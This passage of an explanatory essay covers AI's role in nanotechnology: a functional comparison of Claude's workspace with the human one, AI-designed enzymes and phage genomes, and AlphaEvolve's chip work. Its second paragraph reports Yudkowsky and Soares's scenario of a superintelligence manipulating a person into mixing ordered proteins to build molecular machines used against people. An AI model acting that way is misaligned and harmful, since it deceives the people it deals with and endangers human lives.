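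In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found several close similarities between Claude's workspace and the human one. Dehaene's opinion carries weight because he helped develop the theory of the human workspace, although he and Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress. The similarities are functional and do not establish that a model has experiences. They also give little support to the strong claim, because Claude's workspace developed during training without anyone copying it from the brain.

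Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the same reversal for nanotechnology, but with a much worse outcome. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say a superintelligence could invent advanced molecular machines and use them against people. In 2022 Yudkowsky described one way this might start. An AI would order proteins from commercial laboratories and persuade someone to mix them, and the proteins would assemble into a tiny factory that builds tougher machines. This is close to Drexler's plan from the 1980s, except that the AI does the engineering.

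AI has made progress on the early part of that plan. In February 2025 Baker's laboratory reported that it had used neural networks to design new enzymes, the kind of molecule Drexler had pointed to in his reply to Smalley. That September, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used a model trained on DNA to write whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. Each virus particle is about 30 nanometres across and can be copied only by the machinery of a living cell.

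Credit for such discoveries can be hard to assign. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

AI is also improving nanotechnology in the broad sense. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and refine programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. It also shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

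The molecular results all rely on proteins and DNA in water, and none includes a tool that builds with diamond. A superintelligence would still have to answer Smalley's question about which chemical reactions could build such a tool. Yudkowsky thinks it could work out most of the answer by reasoning and simulation. Amodei's point about slow experiments suggests it would also need laboratory time, and nobody yet has evidence about how much.
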